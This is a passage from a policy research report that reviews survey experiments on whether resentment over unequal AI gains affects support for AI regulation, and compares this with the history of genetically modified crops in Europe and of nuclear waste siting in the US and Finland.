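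The tables also described a kind of unequal gain, in which high-skilled workers' pay rose by an average of 38% and low-skilled workers' pay fell by an average of 25%. People thought automation was less fair when low-skilled workers lost more pay, but the size of high-skilled workers' raises made no difference. They cared most about prices. Fairness averaged 3.52 when the product's price halved and 3.19 when it stayed the same. This suggests that people object more to some workers' losses than to other workers' gains. But the winners here were skilled employees and the tables did not mention profits, so people may react differently to a founder who makes billions.

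Earlier experiments on automation gave mixed results. According to Magistro and colleagues, a British experiment by Jeffrey in 2021 found that politicised rhetoric about automation made people more likely to think the resulting inequality would be unfair, which raised support for redistribution. A year later, Ladreit found that information about automation made firms seem more justified in automating and did not change views on redistribution. Jeffrey's result is the clearest sign in this research that a sense of unfair gains can change what people want from government. But people who want more redistribution don't necessarily also want companies to test their models.

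### Prices, jobs and party loyalties

Magistro, Borwein and colleagues (2025), in *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, compared generative AI with offshoring, in which companies move work abroad. In their study, 6,000 people in the United States and Canada judged invented scenarios whose details varied at random (a conjoint experiment). Participants were at least as sensitive to changes in prices as to changes in jobs in every scenario. They preferred AI to offshoring, especially Democrats, while support for AI varied more among Republicans and Canadians.

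Because prices matter to people, resentment of AI companies may not grow steadily with the companies' wealth. A company that makes its owners very rich might still keep the public's goodwill by selling something useful at a low price. A safety rule that kept a cheap product off the market could reduce the public's goodwill toward the regulator.

The same team also asked people who they thought would win and lose from AI. *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* (Borwein, Magistro and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians, conducted in November 2023 according to a Caltech account of the project. The team used a statistical method to group people with similar beliefs. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes four groups. The most optimistic people expected AI to help workers and bring lower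 prices and better products, while a large share of the public expected it to harm consumers and replace workers.

Borwein and colleagues report that people who saw AI as a threat preferred policies that delay job losses to policies that help workers adapt, and that these beliefs already followed party lines. Their survey had no random assignment, so it can't show that beliefs about winners and losers cause policy views. Party loyalty could easily produce both. The partisan divide may not extend to safety rules, since the policies in their survey concerned jobs, and Democrats and Republicans largely agreed on safety testing in Verasight's June 2026 survey.

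### A speech about tech tycoons

The largest experiment that mentions unfair gains is by Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*. In October and early November 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some of them read a short speech by a fictitious politician, and a control group read none. There were three versions:

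- The optimistic speech promised higher productivity, new jobs and policies to promote AI.
- The pessimistic speech predicted fewer jobs and lower wages, and said that benefits would be "increasingly concentrated in the hands of tech tycoons". The politician promised to protect workers.
- The balanced speech called the future uncertain and combined the other two, including the warning about tycoons.

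All participants then said whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI. In the control group, 64% said yes. The pessimistic speech raised this share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced speech by 4.0, while the optimistic speech lowered it by 2.6.

A message that included unfair gains made people want more government action. But it also included lost jobs and lower wages, which probably caused most of the effect. People who read the pessimistic speech were 12.1 points more likely to mention job losses when they explained their answer. The researchers coded mistrust of AI companies separately, but they merged their eight categories into four for the main analysis, so the results don't show how many readers were thinking of the tycoons.

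People could choose any number of policies from a list of nine. Battiston and colleagues combined two of these, stronger regulation of AI and social media and breaking up big technology companies, into a measure of support for constraints on the industry. Among the 10,877 people who passed an attention check, the pessimistic speech raised this measure by 2.5 points and the optimistic speech raised it by 2.4. The warning about tycoons is unlikely to explain the first increase, since a speech praising AI raised support almost as much. Perhaps reading any speech on the subject made people choose more policies of every kind. The balanced speech raised the measure by 4.8 points, which is harder to explain because its warning about tycoons was almost the same as the one in the pessimistic speech.

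Even if the warning did matter, this is a poor measure of support for AI safety regulation. A person who wants to break up Google or make social media safer for children would count as a supporter, whatever they thought about testing AI models for dangerous abilities.

The effects also faded. About two months later, the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the same people again and found no remaining differences between the groups on whether politicians should intervene or on any particular policy. In the meantime, Donald Trump had won the American election and the German government had collapsed, so people had other politics to think about. A campaign that repeats its message for months might do better than a single reading. But the original effects may be larger than a politician could expect in practice, because people had to answer questions about the speech correctly before they could continue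 the survey.

The speeches tended to weaken the opinions people already held. The increase in concern about jobs came mostly from people who started out optimistic, just as the Cambridge Analytica article had more effect on people who weren't already angry. Messages about AI's harms may therefore be more useful for persuading people who haven't thought much about those harms than for stirring up people who have.

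### Signing a petition

Wanting politicians to act takes no effort, so Battiston and colleagues also put three petitions on Change.org, one to match each speech, and asked people whether they would sign any of them. In the control group, 45% said they would.

The balanced speech lowered willingness to sign by 3.5 points and the optimistic speech by 3.0. The pessimistic speech, about AI costing jobs and enriching tycoons, made no significant difference. The paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, is therefore broader than its results. The drop was clearest in the United States, where the optimistic and balanced speeches each lowered willingness by 5.1 points. The changes in Germany and Italy were smaller and not statistically significant.

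The pessimistic speech did seem to mobilise some people. Willingness to sign rose by 6.7 points among people over 65 and 5.1 points among people not in work, education or training. These groups might well be more sympathetic to a speech about being left behind. But the researchers compared many groups, so a few differences of this size could turn up by chance.

Across the whole experiment, almost 43% of people said they would sign a petition, but about 3% (320 people) did so on the website. Part of the gap probably arose because the polling company would not allow the link next to the question, so the researchers had to put it at the end of the survey. They also could not match signatures to the speeches people had read, so the experiment does not show whether any speech changed the number of real signatures. Of those who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and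 12% the optimistic one.

These results weaken the case that anger over unfair gains will produce strong public pressure. Politicians already see polls in which large majorities want AI regulated, and may reasonably suspect that few of those people would act on that view. But a fictional speech is a milder provocation than a real scandal, and none of the petitions concerned a company that had done something wrong.

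### When the threat is to one's own job

Battiston and colleagues describe an unpublished 2025 experiment by Anelli, Colantone, Gallego and Stanig that tried to make the threat more personal. Workers watched videos of a language model performing the most frequent core task in their own occupation. The videos raised support for restrictions on technology, such as an automation tax and AI regulation, but had no effect on support for ordinary redistribution.

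Workers who watched a machine do their job wanted limits on the machine but did not ask for more welfare or higher taxes on the rich, though people often assume these reactions go together. If other workers react the same way, politicians could not satisfy them just by promising to share the money. But these workers probably wanted to protect their jobs, which a safety-testing law would not do.

Heinrich and Witko (2025), in *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, also measured support for regulating AI after giving people information about technology's effect on routine work, its effect on white-collar work, or a placebo. They expected the information to raise support, especially among people who read about their own type of job. On average it had only a modest effect, but people who knew more about technology responded strongly. The effect may grow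 as more people become familiar with AI, or well-informed people may differ from others in ways that familiarity won't change.

Warnings about the near future seem to have even less effect. Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told Americans that experts expected AI capable of replacing workers in many professions to arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave a control group no date. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes the experiment, which covered 2,440 adults in March 2024. The forecasts together made people slightly more worried about losing jobs to technology. When the researchers tested each date separately, only the 2060 forecast had a significant effect on worry, perhaps because it seemed more believable. Support for job retraining, a basic income and limits on automation did not change, according to the abstract in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*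 (2025).

This experiment could have missed a modest change in policy views. If its four groups were about equal in size, roughly 1,830 people read a forecast and 610 did not. On a yes-or-no question that splits opinion evenly, a comparison of those two groups would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 6.5 percentage points, which is roughly the effect of the pessimistic speech in the three-country experiment. Smaller differences would be easier to miss. The forecasts probably did not change policy views by much, but an effect of three or four points remains possible.

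The videos may have worked better than the forecasts because people could see what the technology did, and a demonstration is harder to dismiss than a prediction. In 2024, many people would have found a forecast of human-level AI within two years far-fetched, and some of them would probably answer differently now.

### Whether worries about AI compete

People who campaign on AI often accuse each other of distracting the public. Critics of extinction warnings, for example, argue that these draw attention away from bias, misinformation and lost jobs. Anger at AI billionaires could likewise draw attention away from catastrophic risk. Resentment over unfair gains could then make safety rules harder to pass, even while making people more hostile to the industry.

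Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the first accusation in three experiments with 10,800 people. Participants were American in two of the experiments and half American, half British in the other. They read five headlines with short introductions that warned of catastrophe, described present harms or praised AI's benefits, while a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep them consistent.

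As intended, the headlines about catastrophe raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause catastrophic harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not lower the rating of AI's capacity to cause present harm, which rose by 0.18 in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the rise in the third was no longer significant after a correction for the number of tests.

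The second experiment produced one exception, in which people who read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of significance after the correction. The larger third experiment did not reproduce this difference. People in every group still thought present harms were more likely than catastrophes. So in these experiments, people could worry more about one danger of AI without worrying less about another.

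This is encouraging for coalitions between people with different concerns, but Hoes and Gilardi mainly report what happens when people read about catastrophe. Reading about tech billionaires might affect worry about catastrophe differently. The present harms in the study included bias, misinformation and job losses but not the distribution of wealth. Hoes and Gilardi also asked about a petition for responsible AI and, in the second experiment, support for AI governance, but their main results concern how people perceive risks.

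Worries could also compete in ways that such experiments can't detect. A person can easily have several worries at once, but legislatures have limited time and campaigns have limited money.

Campaigners who have to choose one message also need to know which is most likely to make people act. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues ranked 18 messages they had written, three on each of six themes, by surveying 1,063 Americans. They showed each person four randomly chosen messages at a time, 15 times over, and asked which would make them most and least likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

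Messages about jobs were the most persuasive, followed by messages about children, as the researchers had hoped. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal. Those about inequality, mental health and existential risk were more often among the least persuasive, with existential risk last. People aged 25 to 34 responded more strongly to messages about inequality than other age groups did.

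The poor result for inequality counts against the idea that unfair gains are the best way to mobilise people, and it fits badly with *UK Compass*'s advice to present regulation as a way to rein in billionaires. The two surveys covered different countries and used different methods, so both could be right. Americans may be less receptive to complaints about wealth, or a message about particular billionaires may work better than one about inequality in general. Wording clearly affects results in this kind of test. One unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health, which would otherwise have been around zero.

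The method only compares messages with each other, so it can show that one is more effective than another but not that any of them has an effect. Trippenbach and colleagues had no control group that saw no message, and they did not measure support for any policy. Their focus groups also complicate the result for jobs. Participants cared a lot about their jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain.

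Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, proposed an experiment closer to what campaigners need. In a funding proposal on Manifund, it planned to show people messages about different harms, such as job losses, AI warfare, surveillance and existential risk, and then measure whether they would sign a petition or join a campaigning group. The budget covered about 1,600 participants for American and British studies with eight versions each, so at most about 200 people in each country would have seen each version. With groups that small, the experiment would reliably detect only differences of about 14 percentage points or more on an evenly split question, and Battiston's speeches had much smaller effects.

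### The missing experiment

None of the studies reviewed here varies only how unequal AI's gains are and then measures support for safety rules such as testing, incident reporting or the power to halt a system. Several come close in one respect:

| Study | What the researchers varied | Closest policy question |
|---|---|---|
| Magistro and colleagues | Changes in prices, jobs and pay, but not owners' profits | Eight policies on jobs, trade, immigration and welfare |
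| Battiston and colleagues | Speeches that combined tech tycoons with lost jobs | Regulating AI and social media, combined with breaking up big technology companies |
| Heinrich and Witko | Whose jobs technology would affect | Regulation of AI |
| Hoes and Gilardi | Headlines about catastrophe, present harms or benefits | AI governance, in the second experiment |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Messages on six themes, including inequality | None |

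In *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, a trial registered in June 2026, Bottan and Preuss (2026) planned to survey 1,500 people and tell a random half of them that AI may increase the returns to owning assets such as shares, software and data centres, and that wealthier households own most of these. This tests the effect of hearing about unequal gains separately from job losses, which the message doesn't mention. The trial also includes questions on AI regulation.

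But participants answer the regulation questions before they read about ownership, so the information can't affect those answers. The trial can only show whether it changes their views on wealth inequality and taxes on capital, which the survey asks about next. An earlier part of the survey may still be useful. Before the regulation questions, participants watch a video that presents technology as a substitute for workers, a video that presents it as a help to them, or an unrelated economics lesson. The registry entry describes the trial as still in development and lists no results.

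Researchers could easily move the ownership information earlier, but the trial would still be small for this purpose. Suppose they asked whether the government should be able to block a risky AI system, which 81% of Americans supported in Verasight's June survey. With 750 people in each half, they could reliably detect a change of about six percentage points, but detecting a three-point change would take about 2,700 people in each group. They would also need to vary job losses separately, since reading about rich owners may make people think about lost jobs anyway.

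Support for safety rules may be the wrong thing to measure, however, because when 81% of people already want a rule, information about AI's profits can't raise support much. A better experiment would ask people to accept an inconvenience, such as going a month without an AI system they use at work while a regulator tests it. If people who had just read about the owners' profits were less willing to accept the regulator's order, that would support the view that unfair gains weaken consent, while greater willingness would support the view that anger at the companies strengthens oversight.

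## Genetically modified crops in Europe

In experiments on AI, researchers can only ask people how they would react to a rule. The history of genetically modified (GM) crops shows how Europeans actually reacted, over thirty years, to a technology that many of them thought served a few companies. Scientists make these crops by inserting genes, often from another species, so that a plant survives weedkiller or poisons the insects that eat it. The European Union already had safety rules for GM crops when the first shipments arrived, so the case also tests whether a sound law is enough.

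### From the first shipments to the halt

By 1990, companies needed official approval in Europe before they could test or sell a GM organism. According to *Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe* (Marris, Wynne and colleagues, 2001), many people in the industry and in the European Commission, the EU's executive, hoped these precautionary rules would prevent public opposition.

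In March 1996, Britain's health minister announced that mad cow disease might have spread from cattle to people. British governments had spent years telling the public that beef was safe. Two weeks later, the European Commission authorised imports of soya that the American company Monsanto had genetically modified to tolerate its weedkiller. The first cargoes arrived in November, unlabelled and mixed with ordinary soya, and Greenpeace began a Europe-wide campaign against them. The French newspaper *Libération* ran the front-page headline "Beware of mad soya!"

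The dispute over Bt176, a maize that produces its own insecticide, did more damage to the rules. Only France was willing to vote for it when ministers met in June 1996. The Commission authorised it anyway that December, as it could when ministers failed to reach a decision. Austria, Luxembourg and Italy then banned the maize on their own territory. Italy soon lifted its ban, but the other two were still in force in 2001. Despite its vote, France at first refused to let its farmers grow the maize. A new government allowed it, but the country's highest administrative court then suspended the permission. Marris and colleagues think these reversals did a lot to start the French controversy, which was not yet a response to public opinion.

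In 1996, a clearly labelled paste made from GM tomatoes sold well in two British supermarket chains and cost less than ordinary paste. Opinion turned after a scientist said on television in 1998 that animal tests on a GM vegetable had shown possible harm, and the press took up the story early the next year. By July 1999, customers had made so many calls to supermarket helplines that three large chains had removed every product with GM ingredients.

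The EU approved no new GM products after April 1998. In June 1999, five governments (France, Italy, Greece, Denmark and Luxembourg) declared that they would suspend new approvals, and the halt lasted until 2004. Nobody had repealed or amended the law on approvals, but it stopped working because it relied on governments that no longer wanted to be seen approving GM products.

### Fear, distrust and missing benefits

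The social psychologist George Gaskell studied these changes through the Eurobarometer, the Commission's regular opinion survey. *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union* (Gaskell, 2000) reported on interviews with 16,082 people in 1999. Among the people whose answers formed a clear pattern for or against GM food, about half of the sample, support fell from 61% in 1996 to 47% in 1999. Among all respondents, supporters fell from 32% to 21% over the same period and opponents rose from 20% to 24%, so more people seem to have become unsure than firmly opposed.

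Fear of harm is the most obvious explanation, and it was common. *GM foods and the misperception of risk perception* (Gaskell, Allum and colleagues, 2004), a further analysis of the 1999 survey, found that 80% of people with clear views on the risks and benefits of GM food thought it endangered future generations. Safety was still the main worry in the European Commission's *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2010* (2010), a survey of 30,800 people that Gaskell also led.

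Discussion groups held in 1998 and 1999 contradicted many experts' view that this showed the public misunderstood the science. Marris and colleagues ran 55 groups with 432 people in Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. Participants knew little about genetics and said so, but groups of people with scientific training raised much the same concerns as the others. Participants did not demand zero risk. They assumed that any new technology would have unforeseen effects, and objected when officials said there was no evidence of harm, because that did not show there was no harm.

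Distrust of regulators also came up in every country. Policymakers tended to see mad cow disease as an exceptional failure that had shaken public confidence, while participants thought it was a typical one. They expected officials to deny uncertainty, act late and enforce rules loosely, and they doubted that regulators had the power and resources to stand up to large companies. Gaskell noted that many governments were promoting biotechnology as industrial policy while regulating it, which made people suspect that profit came before safety.

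Finally, people saw nothing in it for themselves. Gaskell and colleagues sorted the 1999 respondents by whether they thought GM food would bring benefits to many people and whether they thought it was risky:

| View of GM food | Share of respondents | Share of this group who would encourage it |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits and risks | 18% | 52% |
| Benefits but no risks | 14% | 81% |
| Risks but no benefits | 62% | 17% |
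| Neither | 6% | 27% |

People who saw both benefits and risks were about twice as likely to support GM food as people who saw neither. Perceived risk made less difference to support among people who saw no benefit. Gaskell and colleagues suggest that these people had no reason to weigh the risks of a product they saw no point in. They compare GM food with mobile phones, which people kept buying despite reports of brain damage because phones were useful. But support among people who saw no benefit was already so low that perceived risk could not reduce it much further. People who disliked GM food for other reasons may also have been less willing to admit that it had benefits.

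The discussion groups show how the three explanations fit together. Participants expected GM crops to have unforeseen effects, so they wanted a good reason to accept them. One person said that if tomatoes were about to die out and only genetic modification could save them, it would be worth trying. But European shops were full of food, and the first GM crops mainly helped producers. Participants thought biotechnology firms and food manufacturers got the benefits while consumers and the environment bore the risks. In 2010, 57% of Europeans agreed that GM food benefits some people but puts others at risk, according to GMWatch's *Eurobarometer* (2010).

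Participants were complaining about unfair gains, but they objected mainly to bearing a risk without a lower price or compensation in return. Similarly, people in the automation experiments minded some workers' losses more than other workers' raises. Participants accepted that companies pursue profit, as long as someone else kept them in check. They reacted much more angrily when companies claimed to be feeding the poor.

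The same concerns appeared in Spain, where farmers had been growing GM maize on a fairly large scale since 1997 with hardly any public debate. Marris and colleagues therefore argue that the strength of a controversy depends less on how many people are worried than on whether organised groups can mobilise them. The five national teams shared a method of analysis, which may have made their findings look more alike than they were. Even so, the same private doubts evidently led to a crisis in one country and very little debate in another.

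### Stricter rules and approval by default

The EU responded by tightening its rules. A 2001 directive limited approvals to ten years and required companies to monitor their products after release. Two regulations in 2003 introduced a central safety assessment by the new European Food Safety Authority, labels on food with more than 0.9% GM content in any ingredient, and tracing of GM products from farm to shop. Participants in the discussion groups had asked for labels and monitoring, partly so that someone could identify and withdraw a harmful product. Public pressure led to better safety rules than the ones experts had written when the public was paying little attention.

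The stricter rules did not persuade governments to vote for the products. After the food authority has assessed a crop, the Commission drafts a decision and puts it to a vote of the member states. They can approve or reject it by a qualified majority, which now means at least 55% of countries, representing at least 65% of the population. If they do neither, even on appeal, the decision goes back to the Commission, which has normally approved the product. This happened with the first approval after the halt, for a sweet maize in 2004. In 2015 the Commission acknowledged that this procedure, meant for exceptional cases, had become the norm for GM food and feed.

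Abstaining suits a government that does not want to anger its voters or overrule the scientists. Enough abstentions prevent a majority either way, and the Commission takes the blame. Abstaining let European governments distance themselves from expert advice without openly overruling it, the politically damaging step that Majone had in mind.

Outside pressure didn't solve the problem. The United States, Canada and Argentina took the EU to the World Trade Organization in 2003. In 2006 a WTO panel found that the halt had caused undue delay and that several national bans lacked a proper risk assessment, though it did not rule on whether GM food was safe. The three countries won the case, but few European farmers planted the crops and few shops stocked them. When the Commission tried to make countries lift their bans, ministers repeatedly voted by qualified majority to let the bans stand, though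 they could not reach such a majority on approvals.

In 2015 the EU stopped trying to impose GM cultivation and passed a law that let countries ban an approved crop for reasons such as land use, farm policy or economic effects. Governments no longer had to present political objections as scientific ones. Within months, 19 of the 28 member states had opted out for all or part of their territory. Only one GM crop, an insect-resistant maize, remained in commercial cultivation, mostly in Spain. The European Parliament rejected a similar proposal for imported GM food and feed, so the Commission continued to approve these imports by default.

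Europe's restrictions on GM crops clearly count as enforceable regulation. Governments enacted them, companies generally seek approval and label their products, and the main rules have lasted more than twenty years. Approvals have been harder to enforce. An import approval granted by default is legally valid, and European farm animals eat large amounts of GM soya, partly because their meat and milk need no GM label. But an approval to grow a crop was supposed to be valid across the EU, and governments defied it until the law allowed them to refuse it. The system's low legitimacy therefore weakened regulators' power to permit GM products much more than their power to forbid them.

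### American fields and European medicine

American farmers had planted millions of acres of GM crops by the time Europe's controversy began, and these crops now account for more than nine-tenths of the country's soya and maize. The American public hardly argued about them. In the 1999 survey, 69% of Americans thought GM food useful, compared with 46% of Europeans. The United States had not had a mad cow crisis, and its regulators had settled the rules after a long debate before the products went on sale.

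Many Americans may not have noticed the spread of GM food. PRovoke Media's *Americans see risks and benefits from GM foods* describes a Harris poll from some years after 2000 in which 52% had heard little or nothing about it. More people thought the risks outweighed the benefits (43%) than the reverse (38%). This looks more like Culpepper's quiet politics than consent, since the technology spread among people who were fairly doubtful but not paying attention. Their acceptance is weak, though it has lasted about thirty years.

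European attitudes to medicine are harder to attribute to inattention. Scientists also use genetic modification to make medicines, such as insulin from modified bacteria. In 1999, after interviewers described how this worked, 87% of respondents with a clear view supported it. Most participants in the discussion groups didn't know that such medicines were already on sale, but they gave detailed reasons for judging medicine differently. They said that patients who take the risk also get the benefit, that doctors explain the side effects, and that patients can stop taking the medicine. They also believed that testing was stricter and that someone would notice if a drug caused harm.

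Participants knew that drug companies also make large profits, but they accepted this because the companies seemed to be meeting a real need under close supervision. Public support for medical research also depended on supervision. In 2010, 63% of Europeans approved of embryonic stem cell research, but only 12% would have approved without special laws.

EU law treats biotechnology medicines and genetically modified crops in much the same way. The Commission formally approves new biotechnology medicines, which people generally accept, after an expert agency has assessed them and a committee of governments has had a chance to object. These decisions rarely end in deadlock. Similar procedures run by the same institutions have worked badly for genetically modified crops, which people don't accept. This is good evidence that legitimacy makes rules easier to apply, although medicines also differ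 from crops in many other ways, including how much patients want them.

### The 2026 law on gene editing

In June 2026, the EU loosened its rules for plants bred with newer techniques such as CRISPR, which lets scientists change a plant's own genes precisely. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) describes the law's two categories. Plants with a small number of changes that could have arisen through conventional breeding follow a simplified route. Plants with more complex changes stay under the existing GM rules, and countries can still ban their cultivation.

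The new boundary is close to a distinction the public already made. In the 2010 survey, 55% of Europeans supported apples modified with genes from other apples to resist disease, but only 33% supported apples modified with genes from another species such as a bacterium. The survey described both as reducing pesticide use, so the difference in support probably came from how natural the change seemed.

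Legislators also addressed some of the complaints about unfair gains. According to EUbusiness' *Euro-Parliament gives final go-ahead to new GMO techniques for plants* (2026), the simplified route excludes plants that tolerate weedkiller or produce insecticide, the kinds of crop that started the controversy. Companies can still patent edited plants, but members of Parliament added safeguards against market concentration, and farmers keep the right to save and replant seed.

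Shoppers got less, because seed bags must carry a label for plants in the simplified category but the food does not need one. In a statement that EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) published on the day of the vote, critics accused Parliament of failing to protect farmers, consumers and breeders. The discussion groups in the 1990s cared a great deal about labelling because they wanted to be able to avoid GM food and punish its makers. If people discover edited food in the shops and feel that nobody told them, the argument of 1996 could start again. The law takes effect two years after it enters into force, according to Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*, so it will be a while before anyone can tell.

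### What carries over to AI

The GM case partly supports each of the three views about AI regulation. Public hostility helped bring about stricter safety rules, as the view that anger strengthens oversight would predict. It also made governments unwilling to stand behind the regulator's decisions, as the consent view would predict. Companies still obeyed rules from institutions that many people distrusted, which supports the view that law and penalties can be enough. A lack of public legitimacy can therefore block a technology, lead to stricter rules for it and weaken the authority of those rules at the same time.

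The European experience suggests that an AI regulator may find it harder to clear a model than to restrict one. If a regulator tests a powerful system and declares it acceptable, people who think the regulator serves the industry may reject that finding, much as Austria rejected the Commission's approval of Bt176. Ministers might then avoid defending the finding, and a national or state government might impose its own ban. British polls also suggest that the public would be more likely to support an order to halt a system.

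European shoppers gave up almost nothing by refusing GM food, because ordinary food was on the same shelf at a similar price. Halting an AI system would deprive people of something they use every day. Many people already find AI useful, which makes it more like mobile phones than GM soya. If Gaskell and colleagues are right about benefits, AI companies can expect more tolerance than Monsanto got, even from people who worry about the risks.

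The comparison also fails because people often can't refuse AI. Once GM food was labelled, shoppers could avoid it, and supermarkets had to take their objections seriously. Much of AI reaches people who never chose it, for example when an employer uses it to sort job applications or a hospital uses it to read scans. People can't boycott a system they don't know about, and the firms that buy these systems are not losing customers over them. A large-scale accident would harm people who had refused to use AI as much as anyone else. People who object therefore have to act through politics, where AI competes with the cost of living and everything else voters care about.

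People who see no way to object may also give up. Marris and colleagues cite earlier research in which public silence about a technology reflected fatalism rather than consent. Before the first soya shipments, British campaigners told researchers that they were very worried about GM crops but saw no place for their views in the regulatory system. Officials could easily have mistaken this silence for acceptance, but it ended within three years.

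## Choosing sites for nuclear waste

People who live near a nuclear waste repository can't avoid it the way European shoppers could avoid GM food. Spent reactor fuel stays dangerous for up to a million years, and most countries with a lot of it plan to bury it hundreds of metres down in stable rock. In some of these countries a town or region could refuse to host the site, while in others the national government could overrule a refusal. This makes nuclear waste a fairly direct test of whether a government needs local consent, although only a handful of countries have got far enough to compare.

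### One mountain in Nevada

The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 required the US Department of Energy to find a site for a permanent repository by comparing several candidates. Congress expected a second repository to follow so that one region would not have to take all the waste. Nuclear power companies would pay a fee on the electricity they generated, and the department would start taking their waste in 1998. A governor could veto a site, but Congress could override the veto.

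By 1986 the department had narrowed its search to Texas, Washington state and Nevada, and had stopped looking in the east, where most of the reactors were. The next year, Congress amended the law so that the department could study only Yucca Mountain, about 100 miles northwest of Las Vegas. The Speaker of the House came from Texas and its majority leader from Washington, while Nevada had only four members in Congress. Nevadans called the amendment the "Screw Nevada bill".

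Nevada had no nuclear power stations either. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Waste Fund Summary as of December 31, 2025* lists about $2.3 billion in payments from Illinois and none from Nevada. Nevadans would bear the risk of storing waste from generating electricity that mostly benefited other people, much as Europeans thought they bore the risks of GM crops for the benefit of Monsanto. Congress offered Nevada $10 million a year, rising to $20 million once waste arrived, on condition that it give up its right to object, but the state refused.

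Nevada's governor vetoed the Yucca Mountain site in 2002, and Congress overrode the veto within months. The state kept fighting in court and refused the project permanent water rights. Harry Reid, a Nevada senator, became Senate majority leader in 2007, and the Obama administration halted the project a few years later, citing the state's opposition. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026), Congress has provided no new money for Yucca Mountain since the 2010 financial year. A court ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses nuclear facilities, to continue its review with the money it had left. By 2015 its staff had concluded that the repository would meet all applicable standards, but they advised against authorising construction until the Department of Energy had the land and water rights it needed.

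Senator Reid's influence explains only part of the outcome. After he left the Senate in January 2017, Congress refused three years in a row to give President Trump the money he requested to revive the project. Congress never repealed its 1987 decision, so Yucca Mountain is still the only site that the law allows the department to consider, but Congress stopped funding the project.

The failure has been expensive. The Department of Energy spent nearly $15 billion on Yucca Mountain, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Yucca Mountain Is Dead. Except It Isn't* (2026). Power companies also sued the government for missing the 1998 deadline, and by September 2025 it had paid them $12.2 billion, about $1.1 billion more than a year or so earlier (Larson, *Nuclear Waste Storage Sites In The United States*, 2026). Morgan Lewis' *US spent fuel storage liability increases while other countries develop geologic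 repositories* (2024) cites an official audit that put the remaining liability at between $37.6 billion and $44.5 billion. The country has about 99,000 metric tons of spent fuel, and almost all of it is still at the power stations that produced it.

### The American search for volunteers

In 2012 a commission that Obama had appointed recommended choosing sites by consent. The Department of Energy largely agreed, and planned to open a pilot storage facility by 2021. It published a draft procedure in January 2017, days before Trump took office, and the new administration mostly abandoned consent-based siting. The department later revived the approach by funding groups to discuss siting with communities, then renamed it "collaboration-based", and ended the programme in March 2026.

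Two private companies proposed to store spent fuel near the surface in Texas and New Mexico until a permanent repository opened, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed both facilities. Texas passed a law against such facilities and sued. It won in an appeals court in 2023, but the Supreme Court reversed the ruling in 2025 because Texas had not been a party to the licensing case. The Congressional Research Service notes that, despite winning, the developers reportedly don't plan to go ahead against the states' wishes. Neither state had a formal veto, but a company that intends to operate for decades has good reason to avoid a state whose government wants the facility closed.

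In January 2026 the second Trump administration asked states to volunteer for "Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses", which could combine waste disposal with fuel factories, new reactors and data centres. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses Contenders Announced* (2026) reports that 26 states applied and that the department chose five in July. The department, which has an interest in promoting the campuses because it needs a host, estimates that one could attract up to $50 billion of investment and create nearly 25,000 jobs. *Why some Republicans want to bring nuclear waste home* (Portuondo, 2026) reports that pairing the waste with new nuclear projects has worn down decades of resistance. On 3 December the department selected Utah, Tennessee and Oklahoma to begin drafting host agreements, according to *DOE Advances Utah, Tennessee, and Oklahoma to Host-Agreement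 Talks* (Patel, 2026).

So far, the offers to host have come from governors. After the news that Oklahoma was a finalist, the Cherokee activist Kingfisher (2026) objected in *Catching the Nuclear Waste Hot Potato* that the governor had offered the state without asking the people who live there. No state has signed a hosting agreement, and a state's signature would not necessarily mean that the town next to the site agreed. Congress would have to change the law before the department could build a permanent repository anywhere but Yucca Mountain. Members have introduced bills to require state and local consent for a repository, and Nevada's senators have proposed ruling out Yucca Mountain for good.

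### Finland and Sweden

Finland's government set a timetable for disposal in 1983, and a 1987 law gave municipalities an absolute veto over nuclear facilities. The search narrowed to four municipalities. Two of them, Eurajoki and Loviisa, already had nuclear power stations, and support was higher there than in the other two in opinion surveys. In 1999 Posiva, the company the power station owners had set up to handle their waste, applied to build a disposal site at Olkiluoto, the island in Eurajoki where the reactors stand. Eurajoki's council approved the plan by 20 votes to 7 in January 2000, and the national parliament approved it by 159 to 3 in 2001.

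Eurajoki benefited from the arrangement. It could tax nuclear facilities at a higher rate than other property, and Posiva agreed to rent an old manor house from the municipality and lend it money for a new home for the elderly. The veto applied only at this early stage, so the council could not have withdrawn its consent after digging began in 2004.

Local consent did not make the safety review a formality. Posiva received a construction licence in 2015 and applied for an operating licence at the end of 2021. The ministry wanted the nuclear safety regulator's opinion by the end of 2023 but extended the deadline several times. World Nuclear News' *Further delay in Finnish repository licence review* reports that the regulator had found uncertainties in the case for long-term safety that it still needed to analyse. The regulator gave its approval in August 2026, and in October the government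 granted the world's first operating licence for a spent fuel repository. According to World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026), Posiva still has to finish its tests and pass a final inspection, and has set no date for burying the first canister.

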